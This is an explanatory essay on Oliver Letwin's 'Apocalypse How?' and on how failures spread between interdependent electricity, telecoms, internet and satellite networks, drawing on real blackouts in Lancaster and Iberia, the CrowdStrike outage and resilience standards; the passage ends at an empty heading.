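# Oliver Letwin's argument on society's dependence on networked digital infrastructure

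## The book, its author and the imagined blackout of 2037

*Apocalypse How?* (2020), by the former British cabinet minister Oliver Letwin, is about what would happen to a modern country if its electricity and communications failed together. Letwin argues that daily life now depends on the electricity grid, the internet, mobile networks and satellite positioning, each of which relies on the others. He calls the four a "network of networks". Governments and businesses work hard to stop these networks failing but, in his view, do very little to work out how people would manage if they failed.

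Atlantic Books published *Apocalypse How?* in hardback on 5 March 2020, less than three weeks before Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown. Letwin wrote a new preface for the paperback that October. He thought the pandemic had, if anything, made the danger of network collapse harder to see, because governments were again giving all their attention to the current crisis. In his view, the world had been unprepared for Covid-19, an event with a huge impact but a low likelihood on any given day, and a collapse of the networks would be another.

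### Letwin's years as minister

Letwin was the Conservative MP for West Dorset from 1997 to 2019 and served as a minister throughout David Cameron's time as prime minister, from 2010 to 2016. From late 2011 he was also responsible for resilience, the ability to keep essential services going when something fails or to restore them quickly. This was a small part of his job, and he knew nothing about it when he began. A threatened strike by fuel tanker drivers brought him to COBR, the Cabinet Office rooms where British ministers manage emergencies. There, he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he discovered that the government's emergency powers were "powers for having an emergency rather than preventing one". He had to turn to the army to organise deliveries to petrol stations.

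He then began a series of reviews. His written evidence to the inquiry, the *Witness Statement of Rt Hon Sir Oliver Letwin* (2023), lists the risks they covered: flooding, cyber-attack, the breakdown of critical machinery at sensitive sites, failure of the National Grid, closed docks, a shortage of gas, and solar disturbances. Officials had told him that infrastructure was the part of national life least ready for a crisis, so he took it on himself and left most other sectors to a junior minister. He spent little time on guidance documents and sat "hour after hour" with the people who ran the grid, the telecoms system, the ports, the airports and the supply of critical chemicals, cross-examining them about whether the things in their plans existed. As an example of the gaps he meant, he told the inquiry that a local authority may hold back-up diesel that suits its own vans but is of little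 use to care workers whose cars run on petrol.

The book deserves to be taken seriously largely because few politicians have looked at these systems so closely, but it is still one man's account. Letwin told the inquiry that the country's critical infrastructure is "wildly under-resilient", but did not give the operators' answers that had led him to this conclusion. He also showed the failing he describes when officials assured him that pandemic influenza was in good hands and he did not look into it, which he told the inquiry he regretted. In *Why we are fatally unprepared when crises strike*, a review for the *New Statesman*, Oscar Williams (2020) argued that governments in which Letwin served may have made critical networks more vulnerable, and that the book does not deal with this. Williams recalled that in 2013 Letwin had welcomed a research partnership between Imperial College London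 and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Britain later moved to restrict.

In his last two years in office, Letwin focused above all on whether the authorities could still communicate with one another if the National Grid failed. He wrote the book to draw attention to this question.

### Midnight, 31 December 2037

Each chapter of fiction in the book is followed by a chapter of analysis explaining how such events could happen. Williams found the pace of the fiction jarring, with one central character's death taking only four paragraphs, and thought some of the technical chapters self-indulgent.

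The story opens almost eighteen years after publication. Britain has given up cash, its vehicles run on batteries, and its public services depend on cloud computing (distant computers that staff reach over the internet). Most organisations have also given up their older communication systems. Alistair Clark, reviewing the book in Newcastle University's *Disaster Management in a Crisis* (2020), lists their reasons: the old equipment cost money, the new networks seemed robust and well defended, and nobody thought a general failure was at all likely.

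At midnight on New Year's Eve, an electromagnetic pulse from the sun hits the National Grid. According to Glam Adelaide's *Book Review*, the prologue follows three unconnected people in different places. Aameen Patel, a traffic controller in Swindon, has just come on shift when his screen goes blank. He would normally report a fault by video call from that screen, so he reaches for his phone, but it has no signal.

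Bill Donoghue, the duty officer at the Bank of England, is filling in time sheets online when his lights go out, his phone loses its signal and his internet connection drops. The reader sees much of what follows from his point of view. The financial markets stop. Shops cannot take payments, and there are no banknotes to use instead.

Travel fails for a different reason. One of the main characters tries to drive home along the M4 motorway. Cars must register electronically before joining it, but the registration system needs a satellite feed, which has been lost. A car that drives on without registering slows down until it stops. Satellite navigation cannot suggest another road, and drivers who get lost drain their batteries with nowhere to recharge them.

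News broadcasts stop, and emergency crews cannot talk to one another. In *Oliver Letwin's Apocalypse*, an interview for a magazine in Letwin's part of Dorset, Fergus Byrne notes that most hospitals have generators, but that by this date hardly anyone outside the army has even a walkie-talkie. Soldiers can talk to each other, but nobody else can tell them where to go. Robert Shiels, in *Blacked out by a Black Swan event*, describes ministers in COBR trying to judge how far the collapse has gone with no means of finding out.

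The outage is worst for frail old people who live at home. Councils hold their names and addresses on computers and cloud servers that no one can now reach. The weather is cold and the outage lasts five days. Many thousands of people die, a large number of them elderly or otherwise vulnerable.

Engineers have terms for these failures. A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops everything that relies on it, as when losing the satellite feed closes the motorway. A cascading failure spreads because the loss of one part disables or overloads others. When the power fails, the phones fail too, and ambulance crews then do not know where to drive. In a correlated failure, several systems fail at once because they share a cause or a supply. Patel's phone was his back-up for the screen, but it was useless because the same event had disabled both. Correlated failures defeat ordinary back-ups,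 because a back-up only helps if it does not depend on whatever has broken.

Space weather, a term that recurs in Letwin's argument, refers to disturbances from the sun that can induce currents in power grids and disrupt satellites. In the Carrington event of September 1859, the sun threw a mass of charged particles at the earth. Ian Randall's *What would happen if communication systems broke down?* describes the currents this drove through telegraph cables in Europe and North America. The cables sparked, gave operators electric shocks, and in some places carried messages after the operators had cut the power. Randall also reports that some astrophysicists estimate a roughly 2–12% chance of a storm in the next decade severe enough to disrupt modern society catastrophically. On those figures, the storm Letwin imagines is unlikely in any one year but plausible over a lifetime.

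Satellite positioning systems include GPS and its European counterpart, Galileo. Their satellites carry very accurate clocks, and a receiver works out its position by comparing when their signals arrive. Many users need only the time. Banks use it to put transactions in order, and mobile networks use it to keep their masts synchronised, so losing the satellites affects banking and mobile service as well as navigation.

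A black start restarts power stations after a total grid failure without drawing power from the grid. Most large stations normally take the electricity for their pumps, fans and controls from the network they supply, so a few stations with their own generators or batteries have to start first. They then power the others, and engineers reconnect the country piece by piece. The engineers have to talk to one another throughout, which is difficult if the telephones also need the grid.

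### Why this disaster and not a worse one

When Atlantic Books (2019) announced the book, Letwin's editor, Mike Harpley, described it as half "fictionalised parable", and reviewers have also called it a parable. The book uses the blackout to make a general point, and the solar storm is the least important detail. Letwin told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the impacts count, not the causes. The same people lose the same services whether space weather or a hostile state brings down the infrastructure, and a country should prepare its response in the same way for both.

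This applies more to living through a blackout than to preventing or ending one. Better passwords do not protect a transformer from a solar storm, and an attacker who still has access to the grid's computers may switch the power off again as soon as engineers have restored it. Letwin allows for part of this. In *Apocalypse How?*, the people who strengthen the networks' defences start by asking which attacks are most likely, and only those who plan for life after a failure may ignore that question.

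Letwin also chose the scale of the disaster. He told Byrne that he had set aside a meteor that ends life on earth, because nobody can do much about it, and a nuclear war, because civil defence would not remedy it. He had also set aside significant inconveniences in one part of the country, because people get over them. He was looking for very serious events that could still be remedied, and the more he looked, the more he worried about the convergence of networks.

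Letwin kept the story subdued. He thought the whole world's systems could fail together, but he confined the failure to one country so that readers could not dismiss it as an extreme case. He also decided against a cyber-attack, which he said would have been "sexier". The publisher's announcement had promised that law and order would collapse along with the grid, but Letwin regarded riots as "the lurid end of it" and did not dwell on them. He wrote about frail old people because everyone knows they exist, and because their carers need to travel and communicate. A few days of cold weather without either transport or communications would be enough to endanger them.

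A five-day outage in one country is moderate, but the death toll depends heavily on the assumption that Britain will have no cash, no petrol cars and almost no telephones or radios that work independently of the main networks. If some of these survive until 2037, the same storm would probably kill fewer people. Letwin could reply that this is his point, since the country could deliberately keep them as fallbacks rather than leave their survival to chance.

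### The argument and the recommendations

Without the story, the argument has five steps.

1. Dependence has grown. Services that once ran on separate systems have come to run on the same few networks, which is what Letwin means by convergence.
2. The networks depend on one another. Margaret Beckett, a former minister who once had to prepare Britain for the millennium bug, gives an illustration in the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). The telecoms companies could guarantee their service if they had electricity and water. The electricity companies could guarantee theirs if they had telecoms and water.
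3. No defence is perfect. However much a government spends on protecting the networks, some failure will eventually get through, possibly from a cause that nobody foresaw.
4. Institutions neglect rare disasters. Urgent business pushes them aside, and Letwin names five "doctrines of delay" by which officials come to put them off.
5. A country therefore needs fallback options, simpler means of carrying on that work when the main network does not.

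Letwin's argument also depends on fallbacks being cheap, because a reader could accept the first four steps and still reject the conclusion if fallbacks cost too much for something the country may never use. He told the inquiry that the measures which would protect Britain best against the largest emergencies cost "tiny amounts of money". His examples were protective equipment and testing capacity, which he compared with health spending of £150 billion a year. The cost of radios and telephone lines for a whole country would need a separate estimate.

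Letwin proposes deliberately old-fashioned fallbacks for a network collapse. Clark's review for Newcastle University mentions walkie-talkies, analogue telephone lines, and details of critical infrastructure kept in a form that does not need a computer. An analogue telephone draws its power from the exchange through the copper line, so it keeps working when a house loses electricity, for as long as the exchange has batteries or a generator. Because nobody uses such equipment day to day, its faults go unnoticed, and Letwin wants planners to find them by trial and error.

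Letwin would make one person responsible for national resilience, with a small team of experts to put the fallbacks in place. Within government, a "red" team would plan for failure while a separate "green" team kept improving the defences. Ministers would announce the plans in a quiet period so that nobody mistook them for panic. He also imagines a long diplomatic campaign to build support for a Convention on Global Network Protection under the United Nations.

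His ideas about who should be in charge have changed since then. In June 2021 he told the House of Lords committee that neither a minister nor a ministry would ever solve the problem, because both would be short of money. He wanted an independent body set up by law and modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which advises Parliament on cutting emissions. By 2023 he was asking for both such a body and a full-time cabinet minister. In his witness statement, Letwin called the body a National Resilience Institute and proposed that it have about 35 staff and £4 million a year. It would look for gaps in the country's preparations and report them to Parliament, but would have no power to fill them itself. He also wanted the government to hold a large-scale rehearsal for a national emergency at least twice in every parliament.

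## How separate systems came to depend on one another

Letwin first argues that dependence has grown. He bases this on a comparison in *Could it happen?*, the first analytical chapter of *Apocalypse How?*, of life in a developed country in 1977, at the time of writing, and in the late 2030s.

### From 1977 to the late 2030s

In 1977 the telephone service had its own power supplies. Telegrams used a different network, also with its own power, and banks sent each other money by telex, a separate system of linked teleprinters. Customers paid by cheque or with cash from a bank clerk. By about 2020, in Letwin's account, the telegraph and telex had disappeared, and telephone calls and almost all payments ran on Internet Protocol, the common rules by which computers exchange data. He expects cash to disappear too. More than 20% of British retail sales were already online when he wrote, almost ten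 times the share in 2006.

Cars in 1977 needed a driver and a tank of petrol or diesel. Letwin expects electric and self-driving vehicles to be the norm by the late 2030s, and they will need the grid, the mobile network and the internet. Public service staff used to get instructions face to face or over walkie-talkies that ran on shop-bought batteries. By 2020 many had no permanent office and relied on the internet even in emergencies. Pacemakers were by then sending data to hospitals over mobile networks, and Letwin expects smart devices to monitor frail old people continuously by the late 2030s.

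The comparison overstates how separate these systems were in 1977. Petrol pumps ran on mains electricity then too, so a long power cut would eventually have stopped the cars as well. The new connections also vary in importance. A pacemaker that loses its signal keeps pacing the heart and the hospital loses only the reports, but an old person's alarm that loses its line cannot call for help.

### The telephone switch-off

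Letwin wrote that the "plain old telephone service has disappeared", which was several years premature for Britain. According to the government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies* (2025), the industry announced in November 2017 that it would retire the old network. It planned to finish in 2025 but postponed the date, mainly because elderly and disabled people's alarms did not always work on digital lines. The deadline is now 31 January 2027. At the end of October, Jackson (2026) reported in *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital switch* that about 1 million lines still used the old network, 300,000 of them at business premises. The deadline covers only BT's network. Virgin Media O2 and KCOM, which have their own networks, have not set dates, according to *Future of landline calls*, advice to customers from the communications regulator, Ofcom.

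The remaining analogue lines serve much more than telephones. Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*, lists payment terminals, emergency phones in lifts, fire alarm panels, door entry systems and industrial monitoring equipment. Large organisations may also have undocumented circuits, and Jackson adds that owners may have forgotten some of them. Unrelated services had therefore come to depend on the telephone network long before the internet replaced it, and the internet has taken this process further.

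The switch-off also ends the supply of power from the exchange. The government's *UK transition from analogue to digital landlines* explains that a digital line cannot carry power, so the handset and the router both need household electricity. In a power cut, the telephone now stops working unless the house has a battery or generator.

The move from analogue to digital landlines is the kind of change Letwin warned about, and he wanted to keep analogue lines as a fallback. But the old network is wearing out. *Moving landlines to digital technologies* reports more than 2,600 major incidents in 2024/25. Suppliers have stopped making spare parts, so engineers repair the network with parts from closed sections. A country that wanted to keep analogue lines for emergencies would have to pay someone to make the equipment again, which is a problem for Letwin's argument because it depends on fallbacks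 being cheap.

### Restarting the grid

Letwin's claim about power stations is better supported. He writes that in 1977 most developed countries had plenty of fossil-fuel stations capable of a black start, which means starting up without power from the grid, but that by 2020 most no longer had large numbers of them. *Technology Capability and Readiness for Distributed Restoration* (2019), by National Grid ESO, the company that then balanced Britain's grid, likewise refers to the "decline and decommissioning" of the large stations that traditionally provided black starts there.

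Restarting the grid requires control staff as well as power stations. According to a NESO document on black-start strategy, the industry had five control centres for the national transmission system and twelve for local distribution just after privatisation. It has since cut that number drastically, leaving fewer staff to manage stations restarting at the same time. This now limits the whole plan more than it used to.

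NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* sets a legal requirement for Britain's operator to be able, by 31 December 2026, to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. To replace coal and gas stations, NESO is working on ways for renewable generators to start small "islands" of power, which engineers would then join together. The blackout in Letwin's story lasts five days, the longest the standard allows, but the standard would have more than half of demand restored after the first day. NESO can rehearse parts of such a restart but cannot time the whole process, because that would require switching off the country's power.

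### Three kinds of dependence

Letwin treats the way separate systems came to depend on one another as a single process of convergence. That process combines three kinds of dependence, which fail in different ways and need different remedies.

Some services need several networks at once. A self-driving electric car that needs the grid, the mobile network and the internet will stop if any of them fails. If a service needs four networks, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, the service will fail on about 4% of days (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%). Depending on more networks makes the service less reliable, but it does not make the networks fail together.

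Systems that share one supply fail together when it fails. A hospital might have four ways of calling for help, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four happen on the same day is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, which is about once in 270,000 years. If all four systems run on one electricity supply that fails on 1% of days, the chance of losing them all is at least 1%, or three or four days a year. Counting the hospital's systems would therefore greatly overstate its safety.

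Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the British civil service, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that, under financial models used before 2008, certain market movements were expected once in the life of the universe, yet two occurred in a week. He blamed extrapolation from a period of calm markets. Treating linked risks as independent can cause errors just as large.

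When two networks depend on each other, a failure in either takes down both. If each has a 1% chance of failing by itself on a given day, both will be down on about 2% of days (1 − 0.99²), whereas two independent networks would be down together on one day in 10,000. Mutually dependent networks are also hard to restart, because each requires the other to be running already.

The conditional guarantees that Margaret Beckett heard from telecoms and electricity companies are an example of this dependence. They date from preparations for the millennium bug, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The government had set up a separate body to bring public and private operators together, and Beckett told the House of Lords committee that the extent of the links between them became clearer as the work went on. Both industries also needed water, which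 is not among Letwin's four networks. Even if every promise was honest, the country had no guarantee of service, because both networks could stop without either company breaking its promise.

Four networks become a "network of networks" in the full sense only when they depend on one another. Many of Letwin's examples, such as the car and the pacemaker, involve services that need several networks at once. The remedy for these is a simpler way to do the job, such as a shop continuing to take cash. A hospital whose systems share a power supply can buy a generator. When two networks need each other, at least one must be able to start alone. This makes it important to have black-start stations, which can start without power from the grid, and telephones that engineers can use when the grid is down.

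### How much time a battery buys

Back-up power lets a system run without the shared supply for as long as the back-up lasts. Suppose that each of the hospital's four systems gets a battery, and that one power cut in ten outlasts the batteries. The chance of losing all four on a given day falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which is still 100,000 times higher than it would be if the four systems were independent.

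Ofcom's *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), a study of back-up power at mobile masts, cites data from the energy regulator showing that about 90% of power cuts last between three minutes and three hours. A three-hour battery would therefore run out in roughly one in ten power cuts. Many British telephones have less back-up than that. Landline providers must offer free back-up to customers who have no working mobile phone or no reliable signal. Ofcom requires this back-up to last only one hour, though some providers supply up to seven. Ofcom regards a mobile as a practical alternative for most other people.

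The masts need electricity too. Only about 20% of mast sites have back-up power for at least an hour, and 5% for at least six hours. Phones can use any available network for an emergency call, so about two thirds of the population could still reach the emergency services in a power cut of up to an hour, but fewer could after that. Some landline companies meet their duty to provide a back-up with a handset that switches to the mobile network when the power fails, so the landline and its back-up may both stop working in the same power cut.

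Ofcom estimated that keeping emergency calls available to almost everyone for four hours during a power cut would cost about £1 billion. Its new guidance, published in June 2026, tells mobile companies to take "robust measures" against power cuts, as quoted in ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026). The guidance sets no fixed number of hours of backup power for masts, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, whereas Ofcom considers about four hours appropriate for the street cabinets that serve landlines. Switzerland has considered requiring up to 72 hours.

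Three or four hours of backup power would cover most ordinary power cuts. It would do little in a national failure, when the restoration standard allows a full day to bring back 60% of demand. Organisations with generators may also be less independent than they think. Toby Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee about a London exercise that imagined a major power failure. Participants arrived confident because they had emergency generators in their basements and planned to call engineers if something went wrong. Their confidence dwindled over the morning, as they had not considered how to call the engineers without telephones or how long an office could stay open without water or sewerage.

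### Do connected networks collapse suddenly?

The calculations so far treat each network as either working or failed, but real networks can lose many of their parts and keep running. Physicists have studied how many they can lose. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) compared a single network with two networks that depend on each other.

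Each network in their model is a set of points with links between them. Every point in one network has a partner in the other, as a power station might have a computer that controls it, and neither partner works without the other. To work, a point must also belong to the largest connected cluster in its own network. The researchers remove some points at random from the first network. Their partners fail, which breaks the second network into fragments. Points outside the largest fragment then fail, and so do their partners in the first network. Failures keep spreading back and forth between the networks until no more points fail.

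For networks with randomly placed links, a short equation relates the share of points still working at the end (*S*) to the share that survive the first removal (*p*) and the average number of links per point (*k*).

- Single network: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))
- Two interdependent networks: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The bracket is the chance that a surviving point connects to the main cluster. It is squared for the pair because a point and its partner must both connect. A single network keeps a working cluster while *p* is above 1/*k*, and the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as *p* falls to that threshold. The pair needs *p* above about 2.46/*k*, and at that threshold the working share drops to zero in one jump.

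With four links per point, a single network keeps a working cluster until it has lost 75% of its points, but a pair of interdependent networks collapses after a loss of about 39%. Just before the collapse, 31% of the points in each network still work, so an operator could see a damaged but functioning system shortly before losing all of it.

Physicists have since produced the effect in a laboratory. Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Interdependent superconducting networks*, coupled two networks of superconducting material so that heat from one affected the other. Each network alone changed gradually between its superconducting and normal states, but the coupled networks switched abruptly.

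Whether electricity and telephone networks would also collapse suddenly depends on how tightly they are coupled. In the 2010 model, every point relies completely on one partner and has no backup. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) relaxed this assumption in *Interdependent Networks* and found that the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough points depend on the other network. A telephone mast with its own generator does not depend on the electricity network until its fuel runs out. This finding gives some support to Letwin's fallbacks, because even partial independence can change how a system fails.

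Other models suggest that links between networks can protect them. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012) studied overloads in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. In their model, each point can hold a limited load, and when it is full it sheds the load onto its neighbours, which may then overflow too. Adding a few links between two separate networks made the largest cascades in each less likely. Adding many made them more likely, because each network could then send large cascades into the other and the extra links let the whole system carry more load. The links in this model let one network relieve another, whereas those in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues are only dependencies and can only do harm.

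Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) used a more realistic model of the grid in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. They simulated how electricity flows when lines fail, and included a communications network that helped to control the grid while a cascade was spreading. Tighter coupling between the two networks made the system less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case tested, whereas a simpler model of the kind Buldyrev used gave the opposite result. The realistic model is the more relevant test for electricity and telecoms, and its results count against any general return to separate systems. They are less reassuring about the case Letwin cares about most, in which the power has failed everywhere and so have the communications that would help to restore it.

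### Help from outside, and the banks in 2008

Letwin does not claim that separate systems are always safer. *Could it happen?* describes an early-medieval manor whose inhabitants grew their own food, drew their own water and made most of their own tools. They hardly suffered if they could not get to market for a while, but a fire, a poor harvest or the plague could ruin them because they could seldom get help from outside. A modern state can gather resources from a wide area and send them quickly to where they are needed. It relies on the same networks to do this, so it can rescue one town far more easily than it can cope with a failure everywhere.

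He compares this with the banking crisis of 2008. Links between banks normally make each of them safer, since a bank that runs short of cash can borrow from the others. But when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the same links spread the damage through the financial systems of Europe and North America. Letwin concludes that large systems protect people against some risks but greatly magnify others.

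The comparison with the financial crisis works for how trouble spreads, but less well for recovery. Central banks could create and lend money within hours, but nobody can create electricity or a replacement transformer that way. The response to the crisis may be the more useful precedent. Regulators made banks hold more capital, which protects a bank roughly as a backup battery protects a telephone mast. O'Donnell told the House of Lords committee in 2021 that the banking system had "worked rather well" during the pandemic, although governments were also supporting the banks' borrowers at the time.

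## What real failures show about the danger

Two recent blackouts are good tests of Letwin's claim that losing electricity quickly causes other services to fail. The first hit a small English city, and the second nearly all of Spain and Portugal.

### Lancaster, December 2015

In December 2015 Storm Desmond raised the River Lune to the highest flow ever recorded on an English river. On the evening of the 5th, the water threatened to flood Lancaster's main substation despite a new barrier. The network company, police and fire service agreed to switch the substation off before the flood wrecked it. 60,987 homes and businesses lost power at 22:39.

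In *Living Without Electricity*, Roger Kemp (2017), an engineer at Lancaster University, traced what failed next. Most mobile coverage failed because the masts ran on mains electricity and had an hour or two of battery at best. Home broadband failed because the roadside cabinets had no power. Shops could not take cards, and cash machines, petrol pumps and lifts stopped working. Some blocks of flats lost water on their upper floors.

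Landlines kept working in most of the city on batteries at the exchange, but people with only cordless handsets could not use them. Water still flowed from a reservoir in the hills. Trains could run because their power came from elsewhere, but the station had no lights and closed at dusk. The best source of news was a local FM station with a generator and one phone line. It sent a reporter home to a town that still had power, where she could check the internet and phone in the news.

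The university normally emailed its students, but staff had to knock on doors to announce that it was closing early, and relied on word of mouth to reach students in town. The message became garbled, and several hundred overseas students arrived at the police station expecting transport. A care home with 70 frail residents lost its heating, call alarms, electronic records and hoists, and its chef cooked on a barbecue in the garden. Kemp did not estimate deaths or costs.

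The network company brought in 75 large generators, some from as far away as Northern Ireland, and reconnected 22,000 customers on the Sunday. Almost everyone had power by 15:30 on Monday, 41 hours after the switch-off, although a later fault delayed full restoration until the end of the week. Kemp estimates that Birmingham would have needed 750 generators, and that a national blackout would be about a hundred times bigger than that. These estimates support Letwin's point that outside help is limited.

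Lancaster might cope less well today. The wired telephones that served it in 2015 used the analogue network that Britain is now retiring.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years. Robert Shiels, who was caught in the blackout and later reviewed Letwin's book, dates it to 29 April.

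The trigger was high voltage. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage, and generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how this control failed in Spain. Operators had damped some unstable swings on the grid that day, which also raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Many wind and solar plants could not respond to the change, and some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

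At 12:32:57 generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Two larger losses within the next 20 seconds brought the total to about 2,000 megawatts. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected to prevent damage. The grid's automatic defences cut off customers, which helps when there is too little generation but also reduces the load on the lines, and that raises the voltage. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The cascade had taken 24 seconds and happened entirely within the electricity system, so dependence between networks mattered only for what came afterwards.

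Mobile networks failed gradually as their batteries ran down. In Portugal, the share of users with no service rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours, according to *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, a study by the mobile operators' association GSMA. At the evening peak the share was over a third, and in the worst-hit areas it was over 60%. Portuguese masts have batteries that last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, so a shorter blackout would have shut down far fewer masts.

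The emergency number was very hard to reach from Portuguese landlines but worked wherever at least one mobile network did. Portugal Resident's *Future power blackouts* reports that the communications regulator found emergency services also had trouble communicating with one another. This problem had worried Letwin most in office. Air traffic control in Portugal kept working.

Data centres in both countries also stayed open on back-up power. Yet Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARC* that traffic fell by 33–70% at four major internet exchanges, where networks pass data to each other. A likely reason is that homes and offices had no power for their own equipment. The disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola, whose traffic passed through Iberia. The industry standard requires a data centre to store 12 hours of fuel, but Spain's grid took 16 hours to return. A Spanish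 centre that held only the minimum and could not refuel would have shut down four hours before power returned.

Many services failed, but others ran on back-up power, and some of those had almost run out of it when the grid returned. Shiels's phrase "total collapse of all services" therefore overstates what happened.

### How many people the Iberian blackout killed

Officials confirmed eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of them involved the improvised use of heaters, generators or candles. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) looked for indirect deaths by comparing the number of people who died with the number a model predicted for the same days without a blackout. In Spain it found about 167 extra deaths on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, a rise of 2.4%, with a plausible range of 28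 to 300 deaths. Most of the extra deaths were among women aged 85 or over. It found no clear increase in Portugal.

Over the full week, the Spanish excess was no longer clear. Some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. An earlier analysis by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025), estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with a range from 35 fewer than expected to 330 more. Of the 162 dates they examined, 11 had a larger three-day excess. The blackout probably killed more people than the official count, but these studies cannot show how many.

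The blackout also interrupted the electronic reports of deaths that Spain's monitoring system relies on, and they took several days to resume. Ministers in Letwin's story have the same difficulty finding out how bad things are.

### How long recovery takes

| Event or target | Time to restore power |
|---|---|
| Lancaster, 2015 | 41 hours for almost everyone; about six days in full |
| Portugal, 2025 | 12 hours for the transmission grid |
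| Spain, 2025 | 16 hours for the transmission grid; about 18½ hours for 99% of demand |
| Britain's restoration standard | 24 hours for 60% of demand in each region; five days for all of it |
| Letwin's story | Five days |

Spain restored its supply much faster than the British standard requires. Some of the first black starts failed, but by 15:30 others had produced eight working "islands", according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, and these allowed Spain to begin reconnecting to the rest of Europe. Britain could not copy this recovery exactly, because it has no alternating-current link to the continent and would have to rely more on its own power stations.

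Britain's plan for restoring power depends on assumptions that no full-scale test can check. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, assumes that the first group of customers will get power within two and a half hours of the operator confirming the emergency, with another group following every ten minutes on average. The model allows for a 2% chance that any generating set fails and a 5% chance that a group of customers cannot be reconnected at the first attempt. NESO lists as a risk that such assumptions will diverge from what the industry expects, and scores it four out of five for both likelihood and impact, the highest combined score on the list.

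Power stations must also be able to survive for 72 hours without an outside supply. By the end of its 2025 checks, NESO had confirmation that 83% of the relevant capacity would meet this requirement by the deadline of 31 December 2026, a share NESO considers enough. But full restoration may take up to five days, and a station that can last only three may be unable to help after that. A related change to the grid's rules will not reach the energy regulator, Ofgem, until late spring 2027, though NESO does not regard it as critical to meeting the standard on time.

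Five days is therefore a cautious planning limit for Britain. The Iberian case suggests that a grid with little physical damage could recover in about a day, but recovery could take longer if a disaster destroyed equipment, as the flood threatened to do in Lancaster.

### A software update that stopped computers worldwide

Many computers can fail at once even when the power stays on. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon software. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system to detect intruders, so when it crashed, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike later found that the update had made Falcon try to read a 21st item of data when it had received only 20.

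CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers could not restart properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many English doctors' surgeries lost access to patient records. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion directly. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines online and running Falcon was back to about 99% of its usual level.

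The failure struck many organisations at once because they had bought the same product, not because it spread through any of Letwin's four networks. Electricity, telephones and the internet all kept working, as did computers without Falcon. Spare computers did not help if they had received the same update, but paper records or another supplier's software would have. Letwin's case for simple fallbacks therefore applies here too, although his list of networks does not cover this danger.

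### Losing satellite positioning

In a 2023 study for the UK government, the consultancy London Economics estimated that losing satellite positioning would cost Britain £1.4 billion over 24 hours and £7.6 billion over seven days, the latter roughly a seventh of the country's weekly economic output.

The estimate assumes that only the satellite signals fail, so it is a poor guide to Letwin's scenario, in which electricity and communications fail as well. Adding together the costs of losing each network would count some losses twice. For example, a delivery firm whose vans cannot recharge loses little more when their navigation fails. Any such estimate also depends on how long equipment can keep accurate time without the signal, which depends on the back-up clocks that the government and companies have been slow to pay for.

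### What a solar storm would do to the British grid

In March 1989, a solar storm induced currents that upset voltage control on the power grid in Quebec, Canada. The grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, and about six million people lost power for around nine hours.

Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering expected less disruption in its 2013 report, *Extreme space weather*. It estimated that a storm of the severity expected once every 100 to 200 years might damage six large transformers in England and Wales and seven in Scotland. Replacing them could take weeks or months, but most sites have more than one transformer, so the Academy expected only about two points on the grid to lose their supply, with local power cuts lasting a few hours. It also thought satellite positioning could be partly or completely unusable for one to three days.

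Edward Oughton and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a solar storm as strong as the Carrington event could cost Britain up to £15.9 billion without forecasts, but £2.9 billion with the forecasts then available, because operators could prepare the grid. The government's National Risk Register lists severe space weather separately from a failure of the national transmission system.

These assessments do not support the expectation that a solar storm would cause a five-day nationwide collapse, but they do not rule one out. A grid can fail from instability before engineers have assessed any damage to transformers, as Quebec's did. The Iberian blackout shows that instability can also bring down a modern grid on an ordinary spring day. Letwin's blackout is therefore easier to defend as an illustration of what might follow a grid failure than as a forecast of a solar storm's effects.

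### A week of outages in November 2026

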